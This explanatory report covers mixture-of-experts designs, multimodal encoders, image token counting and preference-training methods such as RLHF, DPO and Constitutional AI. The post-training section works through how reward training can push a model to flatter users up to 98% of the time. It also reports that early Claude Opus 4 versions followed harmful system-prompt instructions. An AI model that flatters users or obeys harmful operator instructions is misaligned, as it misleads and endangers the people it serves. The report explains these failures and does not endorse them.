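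### Three published designs

Qwen3-235B-A22B was the largest open-weight model in the Qwen3 series, which Qwen (2025) describes in a technical report. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, released in August 2026, is the downloadable model behind Qwen3.8-Max. In the Qwen names, the number after "A" is the number of active parameters.

| | Qwen3-235B-A22B | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
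|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 94 | 36 | 92 |
| Routed experts per layer | 128 | 128 | 512 |
| Routed experts per token | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Shared experts per layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total parameters | 235 billion | 117 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 22 billion | 5.1 billion | 95 billion |
| Active share | 9.4% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

According to OpenAI's model card, the expert layers of gpt-oss-120b hold 114.7 billion parameters, or 98% of the total, and attention holds less than 1 billion. The model has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers, so each expert has about 24.9 million parameters. Each token uses four experts per layer, or about 3.6 billion expert parameters in all. Adding attention and the output table, which turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, gives the 5.1 billion active parameters that OpenAI reports.

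Qwen gives no such breakdown for Qwen3-235B-A22B, but the model's total and active parameter counts, 235 billion and 22 billion, allow an estimate. The 213 billion inactive parameters belong to the 120 experts that each token skips in each of the 94 layers. Each expert therefore has about 18.9 million parameters, which leaves roughly 8 billion outside the experts.

The three models also handle attention differently. Qwen3 uses full attention, which covers every earlier token. In gpt-oss, every other layer limits attention to the most recent 128 tokens. In Qwen3.8, 69 of the 92 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token, and the other 23 use full attention.

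### The parameter count of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B

The model card from Qwen gives a hidden size of 8,192, which is the number of entries in each token's vector. Each expert has a width of 2,048. In the usual modern design, which this calculation assumes, an expert consists of three matrices, two that map the 8,192 numbers to 2,048 and one that maps them back:

$$3 \times 8{,}192 \times 2{,}048 = 50.3 \text{ million parameters}$$

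Each layer has 513 experts including the shared one, and there are 92 layers:

$$50.3 \text{ million} \times 513 \times 92 = 2.375 \text{ trillion}$$

A token uses 11 of the experts in each layer:

$$50.3 \text{ million} \times 11 \times 92 = 50.9 \text{ billion}$$

The experts therefore account for almost all of the total parameters but only about half of the active ones. Nearly all the other parameters are used for every token, and they add about 44 billion to both counts. Qwen (2026) lists the matrices of a Gated DeltaNet layer in its report on a smaller Qwen3.8 model. With the number and size of the attention heads on the larger model's card, each such layer has about 438 million parameters. A full-attention layer has about 419 million if its gate is as large as its query matrix, as is common in this design.

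| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 513 or 11 × 50.3 million × 92 layers | 2,375.5 | 50.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 438 million × 69 layers | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Full attention | 419 million × 23 layers | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Routers | 8,192 × 512 × 92 layers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 248,320 tokens × 8,192 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sum | | about 2,420 | about 95 |

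Both sums match the published figures, and the download size provides a further check. The vLLM guide lists the 16-bit version at 4.45 tebibytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 2.446 trillion parameters, about 27 billion more than the sum. The difference is probably an extra module for predicting several tokens ahead, which the card mentions without giving a size. One more layer with its own set of experts would hold about 26 billion parameters.

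### Sparse and dense models compared

Whether a sparse model beats a dense one depends on what the comparison holds equal. Most studies fix the computation per token and give the sparse model more total parameters. Li, Rothermel and colleagues did this in more than 2,000 training runs, on models with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. With 50 million or more active parameters, even badly configured sparse models often beat the dense ones. Results kept improving as the total number of expert parameters grew to 128 times the active number.

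At 10 and 20 million active parameters, the dense models performed better than the sparse ones. The researchers suspected a shortage of training data, and when they gave these small models 20 and 5 times as much, respectively, the results came close to those of the 50-million-parameter models. They also split the feed-forward network of dense models into as many as eight parts, keeping all of them active. This made the models worse, so the advantage of sparse models comes from their additional parameters, not from dividing the network.

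A smaller experiment, *Does the Mixer Matter?* (November 2026), is consistent with this. It compared small bilingual models with about 121.5 million active parameters each. Replacing the dense feed-forward networks with 16 routed experts and one shared expert lowered validation loss by 0.08 on Greek text and 0.11 on English text. The loss improved with every random seed. The change also increased the number of stored parameters from 121.5 to 418.9 million.

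Tian and colleagues, who work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, asked how much computation a sparse model saves. They define "efficiency leverage" as

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

where each $C$ is the computation that one type of model needs to reach the same loss. Across more than 300 models, the leverage rose as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share they tested, 0.8%. It also rose with the size of the training budget. To test the formula they fitted to these results, the researchers trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both saw the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation.

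Comparing models of equal total size puts the sparse model at a disadvantage, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token while the dense model uses all of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang, et al., 2025) made this comparison at 2 and 7 billion parameters with equal training computation. Sparse models did best with about 20% of their parameters active, and at that level they beat the dense ones. This result is consistent with the finding that sparser models do better, because the other studies hold computation per token constant. When total size is fixed instead, a sparser model also does less computation per token.

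However, the best sparse model with 2 billion parameters needed 4.6 times as many tokens to use the same training budget. The researchers therefore also trained sparse models by repeating the smaller dataset that the dense models had used. These models still predicted text better than the dense ones, but the repetition hurt their factual knowledge. At 7 billion parameters, the sparse model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about the level of random guessing. A dense model with almost twice the computation scored 31.3%.

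How well a model predicts text is also an incomplete guide to how well it reasons. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that adding experts helped models memorise facts, while reasoning depended more on the computation used for each token. Models that used more experts per token reasoned better even when their pre-training loss was the same.

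All of these experiments used models much smaller than a commercial flagship. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Qwen, which reports that its Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models matched dense models trained on the same data while using a fifth as many active parameters. Qwen is assessing its own products, but its report agrees with the independent results. For a company with plenty of data and a large training budget, mixture-of-experts is very probably the cheaper way to reach a given quality.

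### What this means for the four closed models

These results make it unsurprising that Google and Alibaba chose mixture-of-experts. They also make it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic considered it for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but don't establish what either company decided. A developer might still prefer a dense model because it is simpler to train or takes less memory to serve.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the nearest open-weight relatives of GPT-4o. According to their model card, their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is an extended version of GPT-4o's, and OpenAI reused the filters that had removed weapons-related information from GPT-4o's training data. Neither link involves the experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss more than a year after GPT-4o, as text-only reasoning models small enough to run on a single GPU, and those aims could easily lead to a different design. Anthropic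 released no open-weight model alongside Claude Sonnet 4, so there is even less evidence about its design.

The design of an open-weight Qwen model is not a reliable guide to that of a closed one, even within the same generation. The open-weight flagship of the Qwen2.5 generation was a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a service, was a mixture-of-experts model with 271 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The Qwen3 series contains six dense models and two mixture-of-experts models.

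Models in the Qwen3.8 generation differ just as much. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. Another 51 billion are in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and the system keeps these tables outside the GPU's memory. The model also uses a new form of sparse attention and carries four parallel streams of information between layers. The card for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B lists none of these features.

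The inference is stronger for Qwen3-Max because Alibaba has said that it follows the Qwen3 design. Like Qwen3-235B-A22B, it probably has many small experts and no shared expert. Both models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, so their datasets may well be the same, though Alibaba has not confirmed this. The Qwen3 dataset included synthetic textbooks, questions and code, as well as text that other Qwen models had extracted from PDF files.

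Even so, the resemblance doesn't show how many parameters are active. If Qwen3-Max had exactly a trillion parameters, about 94 billion would be active at the same share as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, and about 40 billion at the share in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

Published weights may not match the product based on them. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose weights are published, accepts only text and always reasons before it answers, while the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images and can answer without reasoning first.

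## How images, sound and video are processed: published designs and experiments

The layers of a transformer work on vectors, regardless of what the vectors represent. A model can therefore process a photograph or a spoken question as well as text, once the pixels or sound are converted into vectors of the right size. Several published designs do this, and researchers have compared some of them in controlled experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed much less about how their models do it.

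### The main designs

The most common design joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns an image into a set of vectors, and a small connecting network converts them to the size of the language model's token vectors. Developers normally train the encoder first on another task, such as matching pictures with captions, then attach it to a language model already trained on text. In the simplest version, they keep both frozen and train only the connecting network. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), this makes training easy but limits how well the model can combine pictures and words, because the encoder can't adapt to the language model.

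Developers can also train on text and images together from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "native" if it learns from all its kinds of data at once, without a previously trained language model or encoder. A native model can still contain an encoder, as long as the encoder's weights also start out random. An encoder-free model cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and uses little more than a single matrix to turn each patch into a vector. The main network therefore has to learn to process images as well as text.

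In a third design, an image tokenizer replaces each part of the picture with the index of the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The picture becomes a sequence of whole numbers, like tokenized text. The model can then generate pictures by predicting these numbers one at a time, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Meta's Chameleon works this way, and the same method can produce sound.

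A single model can combine these designs, for example by using an encoder for input and discrete tokens for output. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 as "natively multimodal" therefore does not establish whether the model has a vision encoder.

### An image in Qwen2.5-VL

Alibaba has published both the weights and the design of its Qwen-VL models, which read images. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a "merger" and a language model that starts from the weights of Qwen2.5. A photograph of 1,200 × 900 pixels passes through them as follows:

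1. The software resizes each side to a multiple of 28 pixels, which gives 1,204 × 896.
2. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. There are 86 columns and 64 rows, or 5,504 patches.
3. The encoder's 32 layers process the patches. Each patch ends up as a vector of 1,280 numbers that also reflects its surroundings.
4. The merger joins each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into one vector of 5,120 numbers. A two-layer network converts it to the language model's size, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version.
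5. The language model receives 43 × 32 = 1,376 image tokens, in the same sequence as the words of the user's question.

In 28 of the encoder's 32 layers, Qwen2.5-VL limits attention to windows of 8 × 8 patches, so each of these layers compares at most 352,000 pairs of patches. In the other four layers, every patch attends to every other, which requires comparing about 30 million pairs per layer.

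The language model also needs to know where each token belongs. Qwen uses rotary position embedding, which groups the numbers in a vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Attention measures relevance by multiplying a "query" vector from one token by a "key" vector from another. For one pair of numbers in each, the result is:

$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top}R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k$$

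$R$ is a rotation by the given angle, $q$ and $k$ are the pairs from the query and the key, $m$ and $n$ are the positions of the two tokens, and $\theta$ is a fixed speed of rotation. The right-hand side depends only on the distance $n-m$. Pairs that rotate quickly help tell nearby tokens apart, and slow ones help with long distances.

Qwen2.5-VL gives each token three position numbers, for time, row and column, and uses each number for different pairs. In a word token, all three are equal, because text needs only one position number. In the photograph, all 1,376 tokens share the same time, but their rows and columns differ. Two vertically adjacent tokens are one row apart, whereas numbering the tokens from left to right and top to bottom would put them 43 positions apart.

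For video, the encoder processes two consecutive frames together, which halves the number of tokens. It doesn't connect one pair of frames with the next. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention between pairs was exactly zero in all 32 encoder layers, including the four in which attention covers the whole image. The language model therefore has to detect any movement that spans more than one pair.

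Qwen2.5-VL gave time, row and column each their own block of rotation speeds. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this uneven division hurt performance on long videos, so the next version, Qwen3-VL, gives each of them a mixture of fast and slow pairs. It also marks the time of video frames with ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", instead of relying on position numbers. The system adds information from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the image tokens in the language model's first three layers.

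Qwen3-VL is an encoder-based model, but most of its multimodal training was joint rather than done with frozen parts. Qwen started with an encoder and a language model that had each already been trained, so the model is not native in Shukor and colleagues' sense. Qwen first trained only the merger, on 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together on about 2.1 trillion more, with sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.

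### Speech in Qwen3-Omni

Qwen3-Omni is an open-weight model that accepts text, images, sound and video and answers in text or speech. Its "Thinker" writes the answer as text and its "Talker" turns it into speech, a design introduced in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025).

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model processes a spoken question. The software converts the recording into a spectrogram, which measures the strength of 128 frequency bands 100 times a second. An audio encoder reduces this to 12.5 vectors a second, so each one covers 80 milliseconds and a ten-second question takes up 125 tokens. Qwen trained the encoder on 20 million hours of labelled audio. Most of the labels were transcripts produced by other software.

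The Thinker is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. It takes the audio tokens as input and produces its answer as text. The Talker, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, receives this text as the Thinker produces it, along with the Thinker's representations of the sound and images in the conversation. These representations let the Talker match the speaker's tone, for example when translating speech. Other software, such as a safety filter, can change the text before it reaches the Talker.

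The Talker produces several discrete sound tokens for each 80 milliseconds of audio. It uses residual vector quantisation, which approximates a value and then approximates the error that remains. For example, if the value is 7.3 and the first codebook offers 0, 5 and 10, the closest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. If the second codebook offers −2, 0 and 2, the closest entry is 2, which leaves an error of 0.3. Real codebooks contain vectors instead of single numbers. The Talker predicts the first token for each 80-millisecond interval, a small extra network predicts the rest, and a final network called Code2Wav converts them into a sound wave.

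Qwen gives the theoretical delay before the first sound when one person is using the system:

| Step | Parameters of the network | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the input, including the encoders | 650 million (audio), 540 million (vision) | 72 ms |
| Thinker | 30 billion | 88 ms |
| Talker | 3 billion | 57 ms |
| Remaining sound tokens | 80 million | 14 ms |
| Code2Wav | 200 million | 3 ms |
| Total | | 234 ms |

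With six simultaneous conversations, the total rises to 1,172 milliseconds. Even under that load, each second of sound takes 0.66 seconds to generate, so there should be no gaps once the speech has started.

Qwen calls Qwen3-Omni "a single multimodal model" and describes it as end-to-end, although it consists of six separate networks. OpenAI's similar description of GPT-4o could therefore also fit a system that divides the work among separate networks. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that keeps the Thinker and Talker but aligns text with speech differently. None of this describes the text-only Qwen-Max models.

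### Experiments with and without a vision encoder

Shukor and colleagues tested whether an encoder gives a native model any inherent advantage. They trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, some with an encoder and others that received image patches almost directly. They shrank each image to 224 × 224 pixels and divided it into 256 patches. The standard data mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents containing both text and images, and 10% plain text.

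The two designs improved at nearly the same rate as training computation $C$ increased. For the best models at each value of $C$, the average loss was proportional to $C^{-0.0492}$ without an encoder and $C^{-0.0494}$ with one, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11% in both cases. Encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, encoder-free models with 1.5 billion parameters answered 47.6% of visual questions correctly on average, compared with 46.8% for models of the same size with an encoder.

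An encoder-free mixture-of-experts model did better still, with 48.2%. Its router was not set up to separate images from text, but some experts came to specialise in one or the other during training, especially in the first and last layers. Letting experts specialise this way worked better than assigning them to images or text in advance.

Most developers use a previously trained encoder, which these comparisons did not include. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models that have such an encoder with models that have none, using mixture-of-experts models of up to 44 billion parameters. The encoder made almost no difference on text. On multimodal data, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss at the largest budget the researchers fitted, but the gap shrank as the budget grew. They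 predict that it will disappear at around 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses in pre-training. This extrapolation assumes that the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. They also expect the encoder-free models to catch up much later on captions and on reading text in images than on scientific questions.

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, dispute Shukor and colleagues' result. They trained models from scratch, with main networks of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, and those without an encoder needed about three times as much computation to match those with one on visual questions. In one comparison, a model with an encoder scored 44.4% and an encoder-free model 39.0%. Adding as many parameters to the encoder-free model as the encoder had did not help, because text and images shared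 them. But adding parameters reserved for image tokens to the first eight layers of the main network raised the score to 45.0%. A similar addition to the last eight layers gave only 35.1%.

The important factor therefore seems to be having some parameters only for vision, early in the network. They need not form a separate encoder or be pre-trained. In these experiments, an encoder that started from random weights did as well as a pre-trained one when the total computation was equal. However, an encoder-free model with a more elaborate first step matched the encoder when it received larger images compressed into the same number of tokens.

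Brown and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. Shukor and colleagues may have trained their encoder with too low a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and their average loss included so much text that it hid differences in vision. The second reason cannot explain why the encoder-free model also did slightly better on visual questions, but a badly trained encoder could explain both that result and the loss.

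An experiment by Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, supports the point about the loss. They measured the loss $L$ on the same text with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image in its place:

$$L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{real}} = (L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}) + (L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}})$$

The first term on the right measures what the model gets from the patches regardless of their order, such as colours and textures. The second measures what it gets from their arrangement, which it needs to read text. In a small encoder-free model, the loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training, yet the image never accounted for more than 0.11 of it, so almost all the progress was in predicting language.

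The arrangement term on those documents was 0.70 with a frozen, pretrained encoder and 0.06 without an encoder. A value of 0.70 means that the correct arrangement made each token about twice as probable on average. Providing the image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two to three points without it.

Ge and colleagues also tried an encoder with random weights, and it did not help. Their run lasted only 8 billion tokens, while the shortest budget in Brown and colleagues' main comparisons was equivalent to 56 billion. This difference probably explains why the two results seem to contradict each other, since an encoder with random weights starts out behind a pretrained one but can catch up if joint training is long enough. Large encoder-free models also learn to use the arrangement of an image. Three that Ge and colleagues tested,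 including Google's Gemma 4 12B, scored between 0.53 and 0.76 on the same documents, close to recent models with encoders.

Developers have not settled on one design either. Brown and colleagues list Kimi K3, whose encoder was trained from scratch with the rest of the model, and Inkling, which had no encoder. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters. These experiments are therefore a poor basis for guessing which design GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro uses.

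### Video in Gemini 2.5 Pro

The lower-token setting in *Gemini 2.5*, with 66 tokens per frame instead of 258, raises the limit from about one hour of video to three. A video fills the context window after

$$t = \frac{W}{f\,v + a}$$

seconds, where $W$ is the size of the window, $f$ is the number of frames per second, $v$ is the number of tokens per frame and $a$ is the number of audio tokens per second. With one frame a second and no sound, the full window of 1,048,576 tokens would hold 1.1 hours at the higher rate and 4.4 hours at the lower one. The second figure is well above three hours.

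Sound probably explains the difference. If the longest recording that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts, about 8.4 hours, fills the window, audio takes about 35 tokens a second. Adding this to the frames gives:

| Tokens per frame | With audio, per second | Time to fill the window |
|---|---|---|
| 258 | 293 | 1.0 hour |
| 66 | 101 | 2.9 hours |

These results match Google's figures. The frames use about a quarter as many tokens as before, but the sound still uses as many as it did, so the model can handle only about three times as much video.

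Google does not describe how it reduces a frame from 258 tokens to 66. These numbers equal 16 × 16 + 2 and 8 × 8 + 2, so a frame could be a grid of image tokens plus two markers, with a coarser grid in the 66-token setting. This is only a guess from the arithmetic. A coarser grid would lose fine detail, although Google says it trained the models to perform "competitively" with 66 tokens.

Google says Gemini 2.5 uses "causal" audio representations to allow live conversation. Each moment's representation depends only on what came before it, so the model can start processing speech before the speaker has finished.

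### How GPT-4o and Claude count image tokens

Developers of closed models publish rules for counting image tokens because customers pay for those tokens. OpenAI's *Images and vision*, a guide for API customers, gives the rule for GPT-4o. In the high-detail setting, the system shrinks an image to fit within 2,048 × 2,048 pixels and then scales it so that the shorter side is 768 pixels. OpenAI charges 85 tokens for the image plus 170 for each 512 × 512-pixel square needed to cover it. In the low-detail setting, the model gets a 512 × 512-pixel version for a flat 85 tokens.

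The 1,200 × 900 photograph from the Qwen example becomes 1,024 × 768 pixels. It needs four squares and uses 85 + 4 × 170 = 765 tokens. If the original were ten pixels wider, it would need six squares and use 1,105 tokens.

The rule also shrinks a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,024 × 768, which leaves less than 7% of its pixels. GPT-4o may fail to read small print in such a picture because the print is no longer legible at that size.

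The token counts themselves are weak evidence about how GPT-4o divides an image internally. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, OpenAI charges 2,833 tokens plus 5,667 per square, so the same photograph is billed as 25,501 tokens, 33 times as many. The smaller model is very unlikely to process 33 times as many vectors. In *GPT-4o-mini Vision API*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that OpenAI acknowledged the high count as intentional and that the count made image input cost the same as with the first GPT-4o snapshot. The counts therefore seem to be billing units, at least for GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o's 85 and 170 may be too.

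Anthropic gave a simpler rule in guidance from the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4's predecessor, estimating the number of tokens as width × height / 750. The photograph would take 1,440 tokens and cost about 0.4 cents at Sonnet 4's price. Anthropic first shrank images above roughly 1,600 tokens.

For newer models, Anthropic counts one token for each square of 28 × 28 pixels needed to cover the image. The photograph therefore takes 43 × 33 = 1,419 tokens, close to the older estimate because each square contains 784 pixels. A token covers the same area in Qwen2.5-VL. Claude may well use a similar grid, but many different networks could process the same squares, with or without an encoder.

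### GPT-4o's image generator

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. An addendum to the system card describes the generator as autoregressive, which means it predicts the picture piece by piece. OpenAI's previous image generator, DALL-E 3, is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it from the whole picture over many steps. OpenAI's description does not rule out a diffusion step in GPT-4o, because a transformer can predict a rough representation that a diffusion network then turns into pixels.

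Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, tried to identify the final stage from GPT-4o's pictures alone. The two candidates were a diffusion decoder and a method that first predicts a small, coarse picture and then increasingly detailed versions of it. They generated 10,000 images with a model of each type, using the same prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. It "consistently" labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion, though they do not give the percentage.

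An important weakness of the test is that the classifier had only two possible answers, so it would have put even a completely different design into one of the two groups. It may also have learned features of two particular generators, such as their typical sharpness, rather than a general sign of diffusion. Yan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's pictures go through an extra sharpening and enlarging step, which could affect the result. Their evidence for that step is not entirely clear, because they report in the text that a detector of enlarged images recognised 99% of GPT-4o's pictures, but give its accuracy as 78.25% in their table.

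OpenAI also published an example picture containing a line of text that gives the sequence as tokens, transformer, diffusion, then pixels. This is consistent with the classifier's result and comes from the developer, but text inside a demonstration picture is not a technical description.

Yan and colleagues also infer that GPT-4o represents input images as continuous vectors rather than codebook entries. Their main reason is that it could not return a picture unchanged when asked, whereas models with codebooks usually reconstruct images well. This evidence is weaker, because a diffusion decoder or an automatic enhancement step could alter the picture however the input was represented.

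OpenAI had no API for image generation at the time, so Yan and colleagues collected their pictures by automating ChatGPT's website. The pictures therefore came from the whole product, including any processing that OpenAI applied before or after the model. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) made only qualitative comparisons, also because there was no API.

A diffusion decoder is the more likely of the two possibilities Yan and colleagues tested, but they have not established that GPT-4o has one. For a more convincing test, researchers could train the classifier on many generators, give all the images the same size and compression, and check the classifier on unseen generators of known design.

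## Fine-tuning and preference training: published methods and a failure in use

Two models with the same architecture and pre-training data can still differ in which questions they refuse and whether they correct a user's mistakes. Developers shape this behaviour in post-training. Researchers have published the main methods in detail, but the four developers mostly just name the ones they used. In April 2025, a round of post-training went wrong at OpenAI, and the company withdrew the resulting version of GPT-4o within days.

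### Supervised fine-tuning

The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same form as in pre-training, but only the tokens of the example answers count:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the prompt followed by those of the example answer, $A$ is the set of positions that the answer occupies, and $|A|$ is the number of those positions. A pre-trained model might follow "What is the capital of Australia?" with another quiz question, because many web pages list such questions. After training on enough examples, the model gives most of the probability to an answer.

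Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to produce a good answer to every prompt, and its loss penalises a correct answer worded differently from the example much as it penalises a wrong one. People usually find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers also train models on these choices.

### Reward models

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To train it, the developer shows people pairs of answers and records which one they prefer. The standard formula turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

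$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for each pair is $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the other answer. If the model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order.

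A reward model learns whatever preferences are in the choices it is trained on. If people compared pairs of equally accurate answers and chose the one that flatters the user 60% of the time, the loss would be smallest when the model scored the flattering answer $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher than the other.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model, sometimes alongside automatic checks, to score answers that the language model writes during training. A reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those that people compared. If training pushed the score up without limit, the language model could end up writing strange text that scores well by mistake. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

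$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

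Under this formula, training can strongly amplify a mild preference. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a plain answer or the flattering one, which earns an extra reward of 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model flatters 60% of the time, as often as people prefer the flattering answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of flattery are about 58 to 1, so the model flatters 98% of the time.

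### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting what remains into that loss gives:

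$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The developer can now train the language model directly on the recorded choices. When training starts, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other answer by 5, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

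The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes running DPO after SFT for one pass through the data, with $\beta = 0.01$. To reach the same loss as at $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probabilities would have to move ten times as far, so the model can drift further from the reference model.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. If the model develops a new fault during training, the data may contain no example of it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's latest answers, so it can correct a new fault, provided the reward model gives those answers low scores.

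Outsiders can rarely measure what each stage contributes, because most developers release only the finished model. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), one exception is OLMo, an open-weight model available before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of instruction tuning.

### Anthropic: human feedback, Constitutional AI and character

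Anthropic says it used human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits to train Claude Sonnet 4. Workers on data platforms give the human feedback by choosing between answers. They also evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, replaces part of the human feedback with a model's judgements, guided by written principles. The original version had two stages:

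1. A model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then receives one of the principles, criticises its own answer in that light and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers, using the SFT loss.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model judges which one fits a principle better. These judgements train a reward model, together with human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning follows.

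The method needs far fewer human labels for harmful content, and a developer can change the principles without collecting new labels. However, if the model misapplies a principle, the error enters the training data. Anthropic says the principles for Claude 4 draw on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it does not say how closely the training followed the 2022 procedure.

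The system card does not explain character training. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had trained Claude 3's character with a variant of Constitutional AI, in which the model ranked its own answers by how well they fitted a list of traits. It may have used a similar method for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also tested versions of both Claude 4 models that had no harmlessness training. These "helpful-only" versions suggest that much of Sonnet 4's tendency to refuse comes from that part of post-training.

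Two mistakes in the training data for Claude Opus 4 show how much a single dataset can affect a model's behaviour. Early versions complied with harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that a business customer places before every conversation. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with examples of such prompts, though it doubts this was the sole cause. Early versions also repeated details from a fictional scenario because the pre-training data included about 150,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic mostly fixed this by fine-tuning the model on the experiment's prompts, paired with answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

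### Google: human and critic feedback

*Gemini 2.5* describes reinforcement learning "from Human and Critic Feedback", in which the reward has two sources. The Data Reward Model learns from people's choices, often among several answers to the same prompt. The Critic is a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. *Gemini 2.5* notes that engineers can rewrite and test a Critic's rubric without collecting new preference data.

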